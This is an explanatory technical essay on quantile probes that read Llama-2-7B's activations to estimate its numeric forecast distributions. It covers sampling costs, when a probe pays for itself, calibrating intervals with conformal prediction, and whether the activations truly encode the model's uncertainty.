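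The following figures for Llama-2-7B are estimates based on published specifications, not measurements. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 14 GB. The paper's hardware list includes the H100 NVL, for which NVIDIA gives a bandwidth of 3.9 TB per second. Reading the weights once then takes

14 GB / 3.9 TB per second ≈ 3.6 milliseconds.

For 150 tokens of input, the cache adds about 0.08 GB per answer. This has little effect on the time for one answer, but 100 separate caches add 8 GB and raise the minimum time per step to about 5.6 milliseconds. A number such as −0.1234, together with the comma after it, takes eight tokens. The pass over the input gives the probabilities for the first token, so seven more steps are needed. The minimum total time is about 29 milliseconds for one sample and 43 milliseconds for 100.

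The measured 1.59 seconds is more than 50 times the estimate for one sample. Ordinary software never reaches the theoretical limit, but it usually comes closer than this. The developers of PyTorch (2023), a machine-learning library, timed a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, the H100's predecessor. A basic implementation generated 25.5 tokens per second, because the computer's main processor could not send instructions to the A100 fast enough. Compiling the code, which lets the software send many instructions at once, raised this to 107 tokens per second, 72% of the bandwidth limit. Even the basic version would generate eight tokens in about 0.3 seconds.

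The probe's timing also suggests that 1.59 seconds is longer than generating a number should take. The probe's 0.034 seconds include a complete pass over about 150 tokens, and a generation step should take no longer than that because it processes only one new token. At 0.034 seconds each, eight steps would take 0.27 seconds, and 1.59 seconds would be enough for about 47. The software may have generated a fixed number of tokens and then extracted the first number, or it may have had some other large overhead. Piskorz and colleagues do not report how many tokens it generated.

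If the software did generate about 47 tokens per sample, stopping after eight would reduce the time for 100 samples from 3.28 seconds to about 0.56. That is around 16 times the probe's 0.034 seconds, down from 96 times. If both methods ran at the bandwidth limit, the ratio would be about 11.

Other techniques could speed up sampling further. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. PyTorch's developers report that this made a 7-billion-parameter Llama about 1.3 times as fast without changing the results. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two raised the speed from 107 to 157 tokens per second with no noticeable loss of accuracy. This change could slightly alter the predictive distribution, though, so a probe trained on the original model's answers would need checking. For numbers with a fixed format, the digit-by-digit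 search described earlier could process its seven quantiles as one batch and take about as long as a single sample, with no probe to train.

### Why the probe equals 20 to 25 samples

Piskorz and colleagues also report that the probe for the mean predicts the true next value of the series as accurately as 20 to 25 samples from the language model. The table shows mean squared errors at scale 1, with the language model's mean and median taken from 100 samples.

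| Forecast | Language model | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0555 | 0.0562 |
| Median | 0.0553 | 0.0561 |
| Greedy answer | 0.0668 | 0.0652 |

Both have lower error than simpler forecasts, whose errors are 0.0878 for the average of the series, 0.1226 for its last value and 0.0717 for a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves. The probe for the greedy answer is slightly more accurate than the greedy answer itself, perhaps because a network trained on squared error smooths out some of the greedy answer's jumps.

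To see where the 20 to 25 samples come from, let y be the true next value, and let m and v be the mean and variance of the model's predictive distribution. The average of N samples differs from m by a random amount with variance v/N, which has nothing to do with y. The expected squared error, averaged over all series, is therefore

error(N) = A + V/N,

where A is the average of (m − y)² and V is the average of v. Extra samples reduce only the second term.

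The published results are enough to estimate both constants. The error is 0.0555 for 100 samples and reaches the probe's 0.0562 at about 22 samples, so

V × (1/22 − 1/100) ≈ 0.0007,

which gives V ≈ 0.02 and A ≈ 0.0553. The formula then predicts:

| Samples | 1 | 5 | 10 | 22 | 100 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.0753 | 0.0593 | 0.0573 | 0.0562 | 0.0555 | 0.0553 |

After the first ten samples, almost all the remaining error comes from A, the error of the model's mean forecast. The curve is so flat there that a tiny change in the probe's error greatly changes the equivalent number of samples. An error of 0.0565 would correspond to about 17 samples and an error of 0.0559 to about 33.

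The equivalent number of samples is also much lower if the goal is to recover the model's own mean, which the probe learned to predict. The probe's squared error against the 100-sample mean was 0.0061, of which about 0.0002 is sampling noise, leaving 0.0059. The average of N samples has a squared error of V/N against the model's true mean, which equals 0.0059 at N ≈ 3.4, so the probe is only about as accurate as an average of three or four samples.

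The two numbers differ because the probe's deviations from m partly cancel the model's forecasting errors. If the deviations were unrelated to those errors, the probe's error against the true value would be about 0.0553 + 0.0059 ≈ 0.061 instead of 0.0562. The probe probably smooths out some of the model's more erratic forecasts. Such smoothing is useful for forecasting, but it makes the probe a less faithful measure of what the model would write.

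The estimate of V also helps explain the large errors at the outer quantiles, assuming both results come from the same test series. One possible explanation was that a few series have extreme answers, such as 96 samples near 0 and four at 20. The variance of such a series is about 15, so if one series in 40 were like this, V would be at least 0.38. The estimate is much lower, so extremes of this size must be much rarer. This makes it more likely that many of the predicted intervals are too wide.

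None of this shows how many samples it would take to match the probe's intervals. Twenty samples contain, on average, only half a sample above the 0.975 quantile, so sampling could be at a greater disadvantage there than for the mean. For each test series in the existing data, one could estimate the quantiles from N of the 100 samples, calculate their pinball loss on the remaining samples, and find the N at which sampling does as well as the probe.

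### When a probe pays for itself

The probe's low cost per forecast comes after a considerable initial expense. Piskorz and colleagues needed up to 10 hours to generate the synthetic data for one scale and up to 4 hours to train one probe. The 14 hours are 50,400 seconds. Compared with drawing 100 samples, the probe saves 3.28 − 0.034 ≈ 3.25 seconds per forecast, so it starts to save time after

50,400 / 3.25 ≈ 15,500 forecasts.

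This mixes times from different hardware. The researchers used two machines with four V100s each (an older NVIDIA processor) and one machine with two H100s. The timings come from a single H100, but the researchers don't say which machines generated the data or trained the probes. At the measured speed of 3.28 seconds per series, that H100 would need almost 31 hours to draw 100 samples for each of the 33,600 series in one scale. The 10 hours therefore probably involved several processors or larger batches.

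A calculation that assumes the same sampling speed before and after training avoids part of this problem. Let M be the number of series sampled for training, T the training time, s the time to sample one series and p the time for one use of the probe. The break-even point is

(M × s + T) / (s − p).

Since s − p is smaller than s, the result is always greater than M. A probe that needs samples for 33,600 series therefore can't save time before its 33,600th forecast, however slow or fast the sampling is. With the published timings and four hours of training, it breaks even after about 38,400 forecasts.

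| Comparison | Initial time | Saved per forecast | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 samples, published hours for one scale | 14 hours | 3.25 s | 15,500 |
| 20 samples, published hours for one scale | 14 hours | 1.80 s | 28,100 |
| 100 samples, all sampling on one H100 | 34.6 hours | 3.25 s | 38,400 |
| 100 samples, published hours for all four scales | 44 hours | 3.25 s | 48,800 |

Faster sampling would raise the break-even point, because the probe would save less time per forecast while taking just as long to train. If sampling ran at the bandwidth limit, 100 samples would take 43 milliseconds and the probe about 4, so a four-hour training run would break even after around 400,000 forecasts. A smaller training set would lower the break-even point, but Piskorz and colleagues do not report how accuracy depends on the number of training series.

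A retailer that forecasts sales of 20,000 products every day would pass most of these figures within a few days. A researcher with a few hundred series would do better to sample, particularly since new kinds of data may require a newly trained probe. When each forecast has to arrive quickly, for example within a tenth of a second, a probe might be worth training even if it never saves as much computing time as it took to set up.

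### Access to the activations

Piskorz and colleagues list the need for access to activations as a limitation of their method. Closed commercial services normally return only text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, so users can sample from these models repeatedly but cannot run a probe on them.

A probe needs only one vector of activations per forecast. The vector has 32,768 values, or about 64 kilobytes at two bytes each, which is small enough to send easily. A company that runs a closed model could also train the probe itself and return the quantiles with the answer, without releasing any activations. Its customers can't train a probe without the activations, so repeated sampling remains the practical way for them to measure the spread.

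## Intervals for the true value

A quantile probe's intervals describe the numbers the language model would write, but someone ordering stock needs a range for how much customers will buy. An interval that contains 90% of the model's answers is only sure to contain 90% of the true outcomes if the model's predictive distribution matches the real one, and the probe's training does nothing to make them match.

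### A model that is consistent and wrong

Suppose a bakery's daily sales follow a normal distribution with a mean of 120 loaves and a standard deviation of 10. A language model's forecasts are also normally distributed, but around 130 and with a standard deviation of only 5. A perfect probe returns 121.8 and 138.2 as the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles, and 90% of the model's answers lie between them. Measured in standard deviations of the real sales, the two ends are

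(121.8 − 120)/10 = 0.18 and (138.2 − 120)/10 = 1.82

above the mean. Only about 40% of a normal distribution lies in that range, so the interval misses the true sales on three days out of five.

The table shows the result for other models of the same bakery:

| Centre of the model's answers | Their standard deviation | 90% interval | Model's answers inside | True sales inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
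| 120 | 10 | 103.6 to 136.4 | 90% | 90% |
| 130 | 10 | 113.6 to 146.4 | 90% | 74% |
| 120 | 5 | 111.8 to 128.2 | 90% | 59% |
| 130 | 5 | 121.8 to 138.2 | 90% | 40% |
| 130 | 20 | 97.1 to 162.9 | 90% | 99% |

Drawing more samples or training a better probe changes none of these figures, because both only measure the model's answers more precisely.

The errors that Piskorz and colleagues report allow a rough check of whether Llama-2-7B's distributions are too narrow. In the comparison with 20 to 25 samples, the model's answers had an average variance of about 0.02, and its mean forecast had a squared error of about 0.055. The two would be equal if the model's distributions were right. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 0.23 and a typical spread of about 0.14. If answers and errors were normal and of this size for every series, the model's true 90% intervals would contain about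 68% of the true values. The variance is a crude estimate because it depends on small differences between rounded numbers, but it would have to be almost three times as large to match the error. Llama-2-7B is probably overconfident on these series, and an accurate probe would reproduce its overconfidence.

The three main ways to get an interval meant to contain the true value are to ask the language model for one, to train a model on real outcomes, or to correct the probe's intervals afterwards.

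### Asking the model

The simplest way to get an interval is to ask the model for one, with a prompt such as "give a 90% interval". *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. One question asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten, in this case 10¹³, so the model only has to get the order of magnitude right. It returns two whole numbers, L and U, and its interval runs from 10^L to 10^U. The researchers fitted corrections on 500 questions and tested on another 500, asking for intervals at 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%.

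They tested small commercial models, among them GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok, as well as three open models. All were overconfident. On average, the commercial models' 99% intervals contained the true answer only 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty hardly helped, as the results for GPT-4o-mini show:

| Stated level | True answers inside the stated interval | True answers inside an interval built from token probabilities |
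|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

These models are several generations old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked eleven models for population statistics, such as the share of people with a certain health condition. Their 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help.

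#### Why the coverage stays flat

Epstein and colleagues propose what they call the perception-tunnel theory. Suppose the model has somehow inferred a reasonable distribution F for the answer. In each reply it uses only a slice of F that holds a share β of the probability, with the slice starting at a random point, and treats this slice as the whole distribution. An interval at level 1 − α then contains a share 1 − α of the slice, which is only

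(1 − α) × β

of F. With β = 0.65, stated levels of 90%, 95% and 99% lead to coverage of about 59%, 62% and 64%. GPT-4o-mini's figures are close to this, given that 500 questions leave a standard error of about two percentage points.

The theory also implies a remedy. With β = 0.65, the slice can start anywhere from level 0 to level 0.35 of F. For a 90% interval, the model reports the point 5% of the way into the slice, so its lower ends are spread evenly between the levels 0.0325 and 0.3825. The 0.05 quantile of those lower ends is at

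0.0325 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.05,

exactly where the lower end should be. Epstein and colleagues prove that this holds for any β. One could ask the same question many times, take the 0.05 quantile of the lower ends and the 0.95 quantile of the upper ends, and get the correct interval for F.

The published experiments do not include this procedure. A simpler possible explanation for the flat coverage is that the model writes much the same interval whatever confidence level the prompt mentions. Repeated questions would then return nearly identical intervals, and combining them would not help.

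#### Stated intervals and token probabilities

The last column of the table is closer to what a quantile probe estimates, because it is based on the spread of the model's answers rather than on an interval the model writes down. Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for the exponent alone and took the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. They collected exponents from most to least likely until their total probability passed the target level, then used the range from the smallest to the largest as the interval.

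These intervals contained far more of the true answers than the ones the model wrote, which modestly supports measuring a model's predictive distribution instead of asking the model about it. However, the 99% intervals still missed 10% of the answers. At the 90% level, the intervals from token probabilities also had a worse interval score (33.3 against 27.9, where lower is better), because their greater width raised the score more than their extra coverage lowered it. Some of the improvement may also come from the method's temperature, which was fitted to the training questions.

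### Training on real outcomes

A network can learn quantiles of the true value directly, with the same pinball loss, if the training data contains true values.

Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025) did this for prices in *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*. They replaced the layer of Mistral-7B that gives next-token probabilities with one that takes the last token's final vector and has 200 outputs, one for each quantile level. They then trained the whole model on descriptions of Amazon products, used cars and boats, together with their prices. For comparison, they trained a small network with two hidden layers on frozen embeddings, which are vectors that another language model computes to summarise a text. Errors are average percentage errors of the predicted median, and widths are relative to the true price, so a width of 0.92 means 92% of the price.

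| Data | Training listings | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B: error | Calibration error | Width of 95% intervals | Network on frozen embeddings: error | Calibration error | Width of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 500,000 | 16.9% | 0.042 | 0.92 | 78% | 0.045 | 16.8 |
| Used cars | 350,000 | 6.3% | 0.054 | 0.20 | 236% | 0.020 | 13.4 |
| Boats | 8,000 | 21.2% | 0.076 | 1.28 | 131% | 0.034 | 33.4 |

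The calibration error here is the average difference between a quantile's level and the share of true prices that fall below the quantile. With an error of about 0.05, a 90% interval could contain only 80% of the prices, because both ends could be off by 0.05 in the direction that makes the interval too narrow. The network on frozen embeddings had the lower calibration error for cars and boats, but its intervals were 67 times as wide as Mistral's for cars and 26 times as wide for boats.

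The prices are also cleaner than those in raw listings. Vedula and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find listings with implausible prices, then removed them from the training and test data. This removed about 16% of the Amazon listings. Human reviewers agreed with more than 94% of the model's judgments, so most of the removed prices were probably errors. Still, more prices will likely fall outside the intervals if the method is applied to raw listings.

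#### Spread within a listing and between listings

In their work on Airbnb prices, Zhu and colleagues changed this design by adding 99 special tokens to the end of the text, one for each quantile level. The model's final vector for each token gives one quantile, so each quantile can use different parts of the description. With the four-billion-parameter model and eight similar listings in each prompt, the average error of the predicted quantiles was 26.9%, compared with 30.3% for Vedula and colleagues' design without similar listings. The 95% intervals shrank from 12.3% to 7.2% of the median price.

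A second dataset, which records the time until a programming question on Stack Overflow receives an answer, was much harder. The error fell from 267% to 84%, and the width of the 95% intervals fell from about 70 times the median to about three times the median.

The Airbnb intervals seem too narrow given the size of the errors. An interval about 7% of the price wide extends only 3.6% to each side of its centre, if it is symmetric. When the quantiles are off by 27% on average, such an interval will miss the actual prices of many listings, unless a minority of very bad predictions accounts for most of the error. Coverage would settle this, but Zhu and colleagues' main results don't include it.

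Zhu and colleagues' choice of loss may explain this. Suppose two listings have identical descriptions, but one always costs $100 and the other always costs $200. Every quantile is then $100 for the first listing and $200 for the second. They minimise the absolute error against such quantiles, so predicting $150 at every level does as well as any other choice. This interval has no width and contains neither price. Minimising the pinball loss on the prices themselves gives an interval from $100 to $200.

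Their comparison of losses supports this reading. When they trained every quantile only on each listing's median price, the average width of the 95% intervals was 152% of the median. Training on all the quantiles with the pinball loss gave almost the same figure, 151%. A single median contains no information about how a listing's price varies over time, so most of the width must come from price differences between listings that the text doesn't explain. The small-sample bias discussed earlier can explain only a minor part. Zhu and colleagues consider the wide intervals impractical. They also note that these forecasts score better on a measure of the whole distribution, which they attribute to the close relation between that measure and the pinball loss. For a traveller who wants to know what a listing costs, though, the wide interval may accurately reflect the uncertainty.

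#### A different quantity from the probe's

Both studies change the language model's weights, and both estimate how much prices vary for a given description. Their quantiles don't measure how much the original model's answers would vary. Mistral-7B could give the same price for a boat a hundred times, and its fine-tuned version would still predict a wide interval if boats with similar descriptions sell at very different prices.

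The two approaches could be combined by training a probe on frozen activations to predict true outcomes. The synthetic series come with a true next value, and the pinball loss needs only one value per series, so this probe would not require the 100 samples that make the original training data computationally demanding. The closest method in Vedula and colleagues' comparison is the network on frozen embeddings, which did badly. But it used a single summary vector from a different model, so its result isn't a fair guide to how a probe on eight layers would do.

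### Correcting a probe's intervals

Conformal prediction leaves both the language model and the probe as they are and adjusts the intervals with a set of known outcomes. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, adapted it to predicted quantiles. They point out that neural networks trained on quantiles can miss far more outcomes than they should, and that the usual theory promises correct coverage only for particular models and very large samples. Their method works like this for a target of 1 − α:

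1. Collect n series that the probe has not trained on and whose next value y is known. Run the language model and the probe on each one to get a lower and an upper quantile.
2. Give each series the score max(lower − y, y − upper).
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call this score c.
4. For a new series, use the interval from lower − c to upper + c.

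The score is the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the interval, with a negative sign if the value is inside the interval. For an interval from 12.8 to 14.5, a true value of 16.0 has a score of 1.5 and a true value of 13.2 has a score of −0.4.

With 99 calibration series and a 90% target, k = 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.8, the interval from 12.8 to 14.5 becomes 12.0 to 15.3. If that score is negative, the original intervals were too wide and the correction narrows them.

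The proof uses the new series' score, which is still unknown. If the new series is like the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score is therefore 90 in 100, and the widened interval contains the true value in exactly those cases. In general, Romano and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α, and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if no two scores are equal. If the calibration set is too small, k exceeds n and the interval has to be infinitely wide, as Dubey and colleagues explain. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration series, and a finite 99% interval needs at least 99.

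The correction works whether the first intervals came from a probe, from samples or from a prompt. On FermiEval, it brought the coverage of all the commercial models close to their stated levels, and GPT-4o-mini's interval score at the 99% level fell from 238 to 109. But the guarantee also holds for bad intervals, including ones that ignore the input. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of forecasts with intervals, similarly notes that conformal prediction wraps an existing predictor and so does not test whether a model can produce good intervals by itself. The probe is useful if its corrected intervals are narrower than those from a cruder starting point, since the correction gives good coverage in both cases.

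#### One constant for every series

The method adds the same amount to every interval, which works poorly for a probe that handles numbers of any size. If the calibration data contains many series in the thousands, c might be 50, and a forecast of 0.3 would get an interval from about −50 to 50. A better method would divide each score by the width of the probe's interval, then widen each new interval by the resulting multiple of its own width. The guarantee would still hold, because the ranking argument also applies to the scaled scores. Dubey and colleagues use a similar scaling, but divide by the predicted standard deviation.

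Adding the same amount at both ends also makes the interval wider than necessary when the model's errors are mostly in one direction. In the bakery example, the interval from 121.8 to 138.2 is too high. With plenty of calibration data, c is about 14.6, and the corrected interval runs from 107 to 153. It contains 90% of the true sales but is 46 loaves wide, compared with 33 for the correct interval from 103.6 to 136.4. Romano and colleagues describe a variant with a separate correction for each end. Here it would produce the correct interval by lowering the bottom by 18.2 and the top by 1.8.

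#### What the guarantee assumes

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration series and the new one is equally probable. A random split of unrelated questions, as in FermiEval, satisfies this, but time series often don't, because the calibration data comes from the past and sales, prices or infections may behave differently in the future. If the errors are normal and their standard deviation doubles after calibration, an interval that used to contain 90% of the outcomes contains 59%. Overlapping pieces of one long series cause another problem, because their errors are similar and 99 of them may carry only as much information as ten independent ones. Using one piece from each of many separate series reduces this problem but doesn't address change over time.

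A calibration set also has to resemble the data the probe will be used on. The probe's coverage of the model's samples was lower on datasets it had not been trained on, and a correction fitted to old datasets could likewise give too little coverage on new ones.

Even under exchangeability, the 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 series, coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so 86% or 94% would not be unusual. With 999 series, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

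The figure is also an average over inputs, so, like average coverage of the model's samples, it can hide intervals that are too wide for some series and too narrow for others. Dubey and colleagues discuss a partial remedy, Mondrian conformal prediction, which divides the inputs into groups and calibrates each one separately. For a quantile probe, the inputs could be grouped by predicted order of magnitude. Each group then has its own guarantee but fewer calibration cases, and the rare groups that most need correcting have the fewest.

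### Predicting whether a forecast is right

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that a probe trained on outcomes can be better calibrated than a model's stated probabilities. It studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model trained to forecast news events. The questions have short verbal answers, such as the name of the court where a hearing will take place. The model reads news articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer and the probability that it is right. The probe uses activations from one of the middle layers during this reasoning to predict whether the answer will be correct.

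On 302 test questions with ten answers each, the probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. The researchers calculated this error by sorting forecasts into ten groups by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The stated probabilities were furthest off at high confidence. When the model stated a probability of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at about 0.75 it was right 44% of the time. The gap between the probe's error and that of the stated probabilities was larger for two GLM models with no special training for these questions. The probe's error was 0.054 compared with 0.287 for one model, and 0.102 compared with 0.255 for the other.

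The probe was no better, however, at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random correct forecast and a random incorrect one, the probe gives the correct one the higher confidence 75.6% of the time, and the stated probability does so 75.8% of the time. The forecaster's stated probabilities therefore rank its answers just as well and are only on the wrong scale. The probe learned the right scale from answers marked right or wrong, and a simple rescaling based on the same marks might have corrected the stated probabilities equally well. An experiment on competition mathematics suggests this. Sarfati and colleagues rescaled the stated probabilities of a model trained to report its confidence, and these had a lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), although the probe still ranked the answers better.

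This probe returns the probability that an answer is correct, not quantiles. It would need some adjustment for numerical forecasts, because a forecast with four decimals almost never matches the true value exactly. One could train a probe to predict whether the true value will fall inside the quantile probe's interval. That would show which intervals to distrust, which a guarantee that holds only on average cannot do. Sarfati and colleagues worked only with discrete events and did not try this.

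## Whether the activations hold the uncertainty or the probe computes it

Piskorz and colleagues conclude from the probe's accuracy that the language model does much of the work of predicting a number while processing the input, and that writing the digits mainly expresses a prediction that already exists. They also conclude that the activations encode the uncertainty of the predictive distribution. The results support the first claim better than the second, because a probe with millions of weights might find general features of the series in the activations and compute the spread from them itself.

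### What the comma has to contain

The comma's last vector only has to give the probabilities of the next token. Suppose one series leads to answers between 12 and 14, and another to answers between 10 and 19. In both cases the first token is almost certainly a 1. The difference in spread first appears in the second digit, whose probabilities the model computes in a later pass. In that pass, each layer uses the stored activations of all the earlier tokens, including the digits of the series. The model could therefore compute the second digit's probabilities from the series, even if the comma's activations held no information about spread.

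The probe takes the comma's outputs from layers 25 to 32, but the layer 32 output can't directly affect later digits. When the model processes a later token, each layer can use the comma's output from the layer before it, so layer 32 can use the output from layer 31. No layer uses the output from layer 32, which only helps to choose the first token.

Given the model's weights and fixed decoding settings, the text of the series determines both the activations and the whole predictive distribution. The activations therefore can't contain anything about the distribution that the text doesn't. But the forward pass can turn this information into a form that a small network can extract. Saying that activations "encode" the spread means that they hold it in such a form, and perhaps also that the model uses it.

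### Evidence that models prepare later tokens

Researchers have often predicted later tokens from activations the model computed before writing them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. The first, pre-caching, is that the model computes things that will only be useful later. It may learn to do this because training adjusts the computation at each position partly to reduce errors on later tokens. The second, breadcrumbs, is that the features most useful for the next token happen to be useful later as well.

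To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they trained "myopic" models, in which errors on later tokens don't adjust the computation at earlier positions. One artificial task required the sines of earlier inputs, and a two-layer model can only do it well by computing those sines in advance. The ordinary model's normalised error was between 0.003 and 0.096, while the myopic model's was between 0.97 and 1.26, hardly better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. On ordinary text, myopic training made the predictions of a small model like GPT-2 only slightly worse, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. The loss in performance was no longer negligible for Pythia 2.8B, so pre-caching may play some part in a model the size of Llama-2-7B.

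Numerical forecasts could produce breadcrumbs almost automatically. The probability that the first digit is 1 is the total probability of all numbers that begin with 1, so a rough idea of the plausible numbers already helps the model predict the first digit. But the probe recovers more than the first token requires. On data between −1 and 1, the first token is usually a 0 or a minus sign, so the model mainly needs the probability that the number is negative. For normally distributed answers, this probability is 16% whether the mean and standard deviation are both 0.3 or both 0.7. The probe's typical error is 0.08, so it would rarely confuse a median of 0.3 with one of 0.7. The comma's activations must therefore contain something else that distinguishes such cases, though it could be just a summary of the preceding values.

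Arithmetic shows how rough such advance information can be. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), Llama-2-7B confidently and correctly predicted the first digit of 592 × 392 = 232,064. It produced the final 4 in only about 20% of samples, although 2 × 2 is enough to determine it. For addition, *The Lookahead Limitation* proposes that models look only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the first digit of the result depends on whether the middle digits produce a carry. They add up to 9, so they do only if the units also produce one, and a model that looks only at the middle digits has to guess. This rule predicts 97.4% accuracy for the first digit when adding two three-digit numbers. Without worked examples in the prompt, Gemma-7B reached 97.1% and Mistral-7B 94.6%, and both had trouble mainly with sums where the middle digits add up to 9. That pattern fits breadcrumbs, since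 the models seem to compute the next digit only as far as they need it for the current one.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found a short range. For sentences from an artificial grammar, the information shared between the model's computation over the prompt and its later states fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. An eight-token number would fit within that range, but the tasks are too different for this to be strong evidence.

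The better evidence for planning comes from experiments that change the activations. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku stored candidate rhyme words in advance, and removing them destroyed the rhyme. In the paper's own experiments, a model completing a program to form the largest number from a set of digits had an internal feature that promoted the word "sort" before the model wrote it. Suppressing that feature led to a program that didn't sort. Piskorz and colleagues cite the rhyme study as related work but did not change activations in their own experiments.

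### Layers 16 to 32

To find out where the information is, Piskorz and colleagues trained separate probes on each of Llama-2-7B's layers from 16 to 32. Information about the mean was concentrated around layer 30, and the median showed a similar pattern. The last layers were the most useful for predicting the greedy answer, although the differences were small. Information about the spread, measured by the correlation between predicted and sampled IQRs, was distributed more evenly across the layers. Combining several layers improved both point and quantile predictions.

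A peak near layer 30 is consistent with the model building up a forecast over many layers and then turning it into token probabilities. But when the model generates the remaining digits, only its last two layers can use information stored that late, so much of what the probe finds there may be for predicting the first token.

The even distribution of information about the spread is harder to interpret. The model may represent its uncertainty throughout its upper half, or every layer may contain features of the series, such as its range or its recent jumps, from which the probe calculates the spread. The gain from joining eight layers may come from complementary information in them, or from the larger networks, which each have about 16.8 million weights instead of 2.1 million and so more capacity to do the calculation themselves.

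### How a probe could compute the spread

This objection applies a general concern about probes to the study and does not come from a published critique. It starts from the fact that a language model's answers probably vary more after an irregular series than after a smooth one. Take the series

0.50, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9,

whose average jumps are about 0.023 and 0.5. Suppose that the IQR of the model's answers is usually about 0.6 times the average jump. A probe that finds the average jump in the activations can multiply it by 0.6 and predict IQRs of 0.014 and 0.3. These predictions might be accurate even if the model never computes anything like an IQR, and the spread only emerges as it works out the probabilities of one digit after another. The synthetic data would help such a probe, because noise was one of the main things the researchers varied.

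This is why many researchers keep their probes simple. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, chose a linear probe because one with several layers can compute the target itself. They also reduced the activations to 512 components, so their probe had 513 adjustable values. Without a limit like this, it memorised its 15,090 training examples. The quantile probe has nearly 34 million weights for each level, and at scale 1 it was trained on a similar number of examples to theirs.

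Two probes trained on the same activations can give opposite answers. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained two probes on the same layers of an 8-billion-parameter model. They compared the probes' scores on failed reasoning attempts that became hopeless at a particular step and on ones that remained recoverable to the end. In pairs with one attempt of each kind, the first probe scored the hopeless one higher 76% of the time, and the second 40% of the time. The probes differed in their labels and other training choices. A quantile probe's output also reflects its training objective, so the output alone can't show that the model has a corresponding quantity.

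### Controls that leave the model unchanged

The most useful control would be to train the same kind of probe on the series itself (up to 40 numbers, plus the series length), with the same samples as targets. If it predicted the IQR equally well, the activations would add nothing. If it did much worse, the language model's computation would have contributed something that a small network couldn't easily learn from the numbers.

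Piskorz and colleagues compare their point predictions with simple guesses from the series but give no such baseline for the IQR. Even a simple one would help, such as the average jump multiplied by a constant fitted to the training data.

A weak baseline can make a probe look better than it is. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model's answers to families of physics questions were sensitive to a shortcut. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, the probe beat a baseline built on word frequencies by 0.11, but beat one fitted to the model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, by only 0.033. With 135 families, the smaller difference could easily be due to chance. Subhnil and colleagues guarded against this by requiring in advance that a probe beat the best baseline that didn't use activations by 0.05. Their probe for correct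 answers missed that margin, scoring 0.81 against 0.77 or 0.78 for a classifier using eleven features of the text. For quantiles, a comparable baseline could use only the probabilities of the first token, which the same forward pass provides.

Another control would train the probe on a different model's activations, for example using Phi-3.5-mini's activations to predict the quantiles of Llama-2-7B's answers. If this worked as well as using Llama's own activations, the probe would mostly be using information about the series, not anything specific to Llama's uncertainty. Rathmayr and colleagues did something similar when they detected unsupported statements from the activations of a model that had read the text but hadn't written it. Their probes scored between 0.879 and 0.894, so the useful information wasn't limited to the activations of the model that wrote the text.

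Probing early layers and untrained models tests how much of the language model's computation the probe needs. Before Llama's first layer, the comma's vector is the same for every series. A few layers later, it contains some information from the earlier digits, but the model has had few layers in which to compute a forecast. If a probe did as well at layer 3 as at layer 30, it would probably be doing most of the forecasting itself. An untrained model with random weights also mixes information from earlier tokens into the comma's activations. If a probe did equally well on that model, the language model's training would not have contributed to the result.

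Hewitt and Liang's control tasks (2019) measure what a probe can learn by itself. In the original version, each word gets an arbitrary label, so a probe can learn the labels well only by memorising them. For a quantile probe, one could assign an arbitrary IQR to each possible last value of a series, rounded to one decimal. The activations can't represent these invented IQRs themselves, so a probe that predicted them almost as accurately as the real ones would be too powerful to show much about the model.

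#### What a linear probe would show

The restriction to a weighted sum limits a linear probe more for the spread than for the median. If the activations contained the individual values of a series, a linear probe could make its own forecast by doubling the last value and subtracting the one before:

2 × 12.9 − 12.4 = 13.4.

A linear probe couldn't calculate the spread from a weighted sum of the series' values. The series 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and its mirror image −0.2, 0.1, −0.3 have the same spread, but any weighted sum of their values changes sign between them. If a linear probe predicted the IQR accurately from the activations, the language model must already have done the nonlinear part of the calculation. Wu and colleagues relied on the same principle in their artificial task. The sines were almost uncorrelated with the inputs, so a linear probe couldn't have computed them.

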